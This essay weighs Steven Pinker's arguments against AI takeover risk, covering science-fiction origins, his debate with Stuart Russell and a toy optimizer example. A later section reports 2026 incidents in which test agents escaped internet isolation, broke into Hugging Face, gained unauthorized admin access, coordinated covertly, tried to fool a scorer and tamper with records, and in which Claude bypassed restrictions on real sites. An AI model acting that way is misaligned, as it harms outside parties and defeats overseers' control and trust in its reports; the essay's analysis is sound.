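People who worry about AI have discussed on their own forums how much its association with science fiction should count. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects rules of thumb that might lead a busy researcher to dismiss existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. One is that the concern came from Hollywood, not from AI researchers. Another is that alarmists about new technology have a poor record. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on the list, found six of the rules compelling and became distinctly more sceptical of AI risk because of them. The six included the alarmists' record but not the link to science fiction. That distinction seems right, since a poor record is at least evidence about how often alarms come true.

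A commenter in *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* accepts heuristics like these for a first judgement of a field, but says that people who have engaged with the arguments should either find a real disagreement with the assumptions or the logic, or take the conclusion more seriously. By this standard, "it's science fiction" is a reasonable objection from someone who has only ten minutes to consider the question. Pinker doesn't need it, because he has been writing about AI for over a decade and has plenty of real disagreements.

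*Current AI harms are also sci-fi* argues that it is a fallacy to dismiss future dangers because they appear in fiction, though it doesn't use the term "genetic fallacy". It points out that fiction also anticipated the harms AI is already causing. In a 1958 story, a man wins an art competition with a machine's drawing, and in 2022 an image made with the program Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In another 1958 story, the authorities arrest a man because a computer has predicted a crime. If appearing in fiction discredited a worry, it would have discredited these too.

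One commenter replied that sceptics use "it's science fiction" as shorthand for saying that there is no clear sign of a takeover and no route to one through well-understood phenomena, so anyone who expects it soon is probably treating fiction as a guide. Teleportation and faster-than-light travel, for example, are common in fiction and nowhere near happening. This is a better argument, but it depends almost entirely on the claim about signs and routes. If that claim were true, the worry would be weak whether or not it had ever appeared in fiction. The claim could also stop being true as AI systems improve, even though the origin of the idea stays the same.

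Fiction is also a poor guide when it reassures. Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom thinks sudden extinction may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots.

### Hopeful myths

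Anyone who discounts the fear of AI because it has origins in myth should also discount the promise that AI will end poverty and death, which has origins in myth too. Alchemists looked for an elixir of life, and in the *Iliad* Hephaestus has golden maidservants who can think and speak. Allen Newell hoped that people would use computing to build an enchanted land.

It is fair to reply that progress is an old myth too, but this does little to weaken Pinker's case, because his optimism rests on statistics. In his 2019 essay, Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, and it would be silly to answer those figures by calling progress a myth. His opponents can likewise say that their fears rest on arguments, and comparing those fears to the Golem and Frankenstein then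 does equally little to weaken their case.

Pinker might answer that pessimism has an unfair advantage. In the Globe and Mail article, he says that estimates of disaster are too high because of a bias towards bad news and a market for gravitas, in which people who predict doom seem responsible and calmer people seem naive. That may be true of commentators, but it is less obviously true of the technology industry, where optimism attracts investment. Another commenter on the list of heuristics suggests that AI researchers have a motive to reject the risk, because accepting it would make them "the bad guy" and threaten their income and status. Hansen and Tickner also describe industries that deliberately spread doubt about the hazards of their products.

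In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) answers Pinker's point about psychology more directly. He writes that scholars of catastrophic risk know that people overrate specific, vivid scenarios, and that they work systematically to avoid this. Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, so Pinker could doubt that these scholars succeed. But they could raise the same doubt about him, and the two sides could keep attributing each other's beliefs to bias indefinitely. Yudkowsky's rule for such disputes is that technical arguments take priority wherever they exist.

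## Whether takeover arguments depend on a rebellious machine

Pinker's main arguments about AI are technical, so the charge of genetic fallacy doesn't apply to them. He argues that intelligence is different from wanting power, so nobody should expect a clever machine to rebel. He also argues that the value-alignment scenarios, which involve no rebellion, make no sense on their own terms. If he is right about both, the case for fearing AI takeover is seriously weakened, whatever the origin of the fear.

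### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In the Popular Science adaptation, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is competitive, so in our species reasoning comes with drives to dominate rivals and amass resources. Pinker thinks people who expect a superintelligent machine to treat us as we have treated other animals are mistaking a quirk of the human brain for a feature of intelligence. He compares that fear to worrying that jet planes will start seizing our cattle now that they have surpassed eagles. A designed machine could be as selfless as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

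Pinker adds that a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI with a design for a faster chip would still need someone to manufacture it, in plants that depend on energy and materials from around the world.

Pinker's argument about motivation is largely right, and people who worry about AI mostly accept it as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But removing a reason to expect hostility doesn't show that a machine would be kind. A very intelligent machine could have a goal that is incompatible with human survival, and how likely that is depends on how its developers give it goals.

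### Scenarios that refute themselves

Pinker thinks the value-alignment scenarios need both foolish engineers and a foolish machine. In his view, intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means. He mentions the robot in the television comedy *Get Smart* that hears "Kill the light" and shoots it with a pistol. The AI that floods a town would be making the same kind of mistake.

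This argument works well against the fear of a machine that misunderstands its instructions. However, a machine could understand them perfectly and still do something else, just as a swindler knows exactly what his victims want. To act on its understanding, it would need the goal of doing what people want, and Pinker himself argues that intelligence doesn't supply goals. The more sharply he separates intelligence from goals, the less he can rely on a machine's intelligence to keep it well behaved. Its good behavior would then depend on engineers giving it the right goals and testing it properly.

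### The conversation with Stuart Russell

In 2018, Pinker quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, to support his own view that safe AI is simply AI, just as civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because that is what building bridges means. But Russell thinks the usual way of building AI could lead to a loss of control. He and Pinker discussed this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020).

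Pinker opened by saying that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and lose nothing. He repeated his argument about natural selection, then rejected as fallacious a subtler claim, that any machine with a goal must protect itself because it can't reach the goal if it no longer exists. As counterexamples, he said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because its programming serves the colony.

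Russell didn't respond to the examples of the iPhone and the bee. They refute the claim that every complex system must preserve itself at all costs, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a system capable of planning will tend to protect itself when surviving helps it reach its goal. An iPhone doesn't choose between plans for reaching a goal, so it has no use for self-protection. The bee gives up its life because doing so helps the colony.

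Russell accused Pinker of knocking down "one straw man after another". He knew of no serious thinker who believed that the problem was a will to dominate. Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips was a thought experiment, meant to show how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-sounding goals. Russell also suggested dropping the word "intelligent", because Pinker seemed to use it to mean "behaves as we would wish". He preferred to talk about an optimizer, a system that finds the best way to achieve whatever objective people give it. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he said that a very powerful optimizer would, even without any love of power, seek more computing power and other resources as an instrumental goal, because they help with whatever its objective is.

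Pinker agreed that a powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but thought that it would be "self-evidently unintelligent" and that nobody would put it in charge of anything. Even a car has more than one goal, he said, which is why it has brakes and a catalytic converter. He also denied inventing straw men, pointing out that the example of an AI that gives people tumours in order to cure cancer came from Russell's book.

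Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". However many goals a system has, they amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong if it leaves out something people care about. An objective with a thousand terms might still lack a million others. Many people would be upset if the sky turned orange with pink stripes, for example, but no list of human values includes the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it.

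Pinker then relied on testing, though he conceded that he may have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell answered that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit. He added that to test an AI more powerful than humanity, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the system might use it.

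Pinker's best reply was that this complexity also protects people. If the world is too unpredictable for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too unpredictable for the machine to defeat every attempt to control it. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which the machine's plan works flawlessly, but it is less reassuring about machines that fail often and keep trying.

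Near the end, Russell described an exchange with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook. LeCun had told him that a company would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximizing clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped years ago because it was the wrong objective.

Russell and Pinker differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Russell did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, followed by either a solution or strong restrictions. But he thought this would happen only if people discussed possible failures openly. Pinker worried that speculation about extinction was drawing clever people away from work on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war.

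### An incomplete objective in numbers

Russell said that an optimizer will typically push whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. Suppose a system divides 100 units of water among three uses, in amounts *a*, *b* and *y*, and its objective is to make √*a* + √*b* as large as possible. Each extra unit given to *a* or *b* adds less than the one before, so the system does best to split the water equally between them. It gives none to *y*, because moving water from *y* to *a* or *b* would always raise the score. The system therefore chooses 50, 50 and 0, for a score of about 14.1.

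If people care about *y* just as much as the other two, their objective also includes √*y*, and the best division becomes a third each. That division is worth about 17.3 to them, compared with 14.1 for the system's choice of 50, 50 and 0. Moving one unit from *a* to *y* from that starting point would lower the system's score by only 0.07 and make people better off by 0.93. The system won't do it, because its objective leaves out *y* and the move would only lower its score. It doesn't need to resent the people who depend on *y*, and may have no information about them.

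Putting *y* on the list isn't enough if its weight is wrong. With a tenth of the weight of the other two, it would get only about half a unit of water, because the amounts that maximize the score are proportional to the squares of the weights. The example also shows why resources are useful. With 200 units, the original score would rise to 20, so a system that could take water from elsewhere would raise its score by doing so and lower it by letting anyone take water back for *y*.

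None of this shows that real AI systems optimize this way. A language model picks up its tendencies in training, not from a written formula like √*a* + √*b*, and those tendencies may be inconsistent or easily satisfied. The example also assumes that the system controls all the water and that nobody steps in when *y* runs dry. In most real cases, someone would notice and change the objective. A takeover would require a system that could stop them, and the arithmetic doesn't show how likely that is.

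### The agents that broke out in 2026

In 2018 Pinker wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab or enslaving their programmers". The part about taking over the lab is no longer true. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models and had tried to cut their agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They later gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

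METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three researchers to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

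The agents' apparent motive was closer to that of a student cheating in an exam than to that of a rebellious robot in a film. Many of them had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI says that these efforts did not improve their scores.

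Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary with the same title, that the agents tried to tamper with records of their work but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The evidence about motives is limited because it comes largely from the models' written reasoning. There was so much of this reasoning that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents were often unreliable.

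These agents resemble Russell's optimizer more than Frankenstein's creature. A passing score leaves out the interests of Hugging Face, just as √*a* + √*b* leaves out *y*. Some agents even stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might help the group, which are instrumental goals. Unlike with Russell's optimizer, though, nobody had written the wrong objective into a formula. OpenAI suspects that training reinforced some kinds of cheating, and that training agents to work in teams led to the unauthorized messages.

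The incident poses a problem for Pinker's claim that the alignment scenarios refute themselves. Agents that could find unknown security flaws misjudged how the scorer would grade them, and a leading AI company ran them with reduced safeguards. Misunderstood instructions weren't the main problem either, since one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then added "Yet goal solution".

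The incident also complicates his faith in testing, because the harm happened during a test. Engineers who want to know whether a model can break into computers have to let it try, so the test is only as safe as the barriers around it. The agents reached another company's systems without anyone agreeing to help them, so they weren't brains in a vat. But they still ran on hardware that people owned and could switch off, and they came nowhere near lasting control over human affairs.

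Pinker could find some support in OpenAI's account too. OpenAI found that rerunning the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Afterwards, OpenAI tightened its security and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This response fits Pinker's description of how engineers deal with dangerous technology, and the incident looks like the early warning that Russell expected.

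But the safeguards can only work where companies use them, and OpenAI did not run its existing monitors for its models' reasoning on this test. One of its teams had noticed message board activity in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

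Anthropic had similar problems. Its models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a partner left a test connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was reckless, meaning it was willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

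Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, but Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

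In these cases, AI systems broke rules and got past barriers but showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone. The extermination in *AI 2027* has a similar logic, although it is fictional and vastly worse, and the AI puts it off until its alignment seems assured. Pinker could fairly say that this is still a machine turning on its makers, as in *Frankenstein*. But his argument about natural selection is about motive, and it doesn't rule out a machine that acts like a rebel for other reasons.

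### Pinker's statements since 2020

Since his conversation with Russell, Pinker has continued to discuss the nature of intelligence, including by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who had published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that arguments about IQ may have primed people to see intelligence as a single scale covering animals, humans and machines. If so, the idea of superintelligence may come more from psychologists than from the Golem myth. But like the comparison with myths, this would explain why people believe in superintelligence without showing that they are wrong.

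In the September 2026 letter to Alexander, Pinker gave the paperclip machine as his first example of a preposterous scenario, six years after Russell had told him that it was a thought experiment, not a forecast. His November essay has a better target in *AI 2027*, which is meant as a forecast. Pinker points out that its authors named 2027 as the most likely year, although their median estimates were later. He also reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

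Days later, he was a guest on Shermer's podcast. Shermer (2026) introduces the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Pinker had already given his answers to the first two questions in 2018.

Pinker's concessions have changed more than his argument. In 2015 he dismissed the worry as wasted energy, but by 2020 he accepted that people ought to worry about the ordinary safety of AI, and objected mainly to calling the risk "existential". In his 2026 letter he accepts that the dangers are real but warns that "doomerism may be counterproductive". This brings him closer to Russell, who in 2020 also doubted that AI would destroy humanity but thought that engineers could not prevent the worst failures without talking about them.
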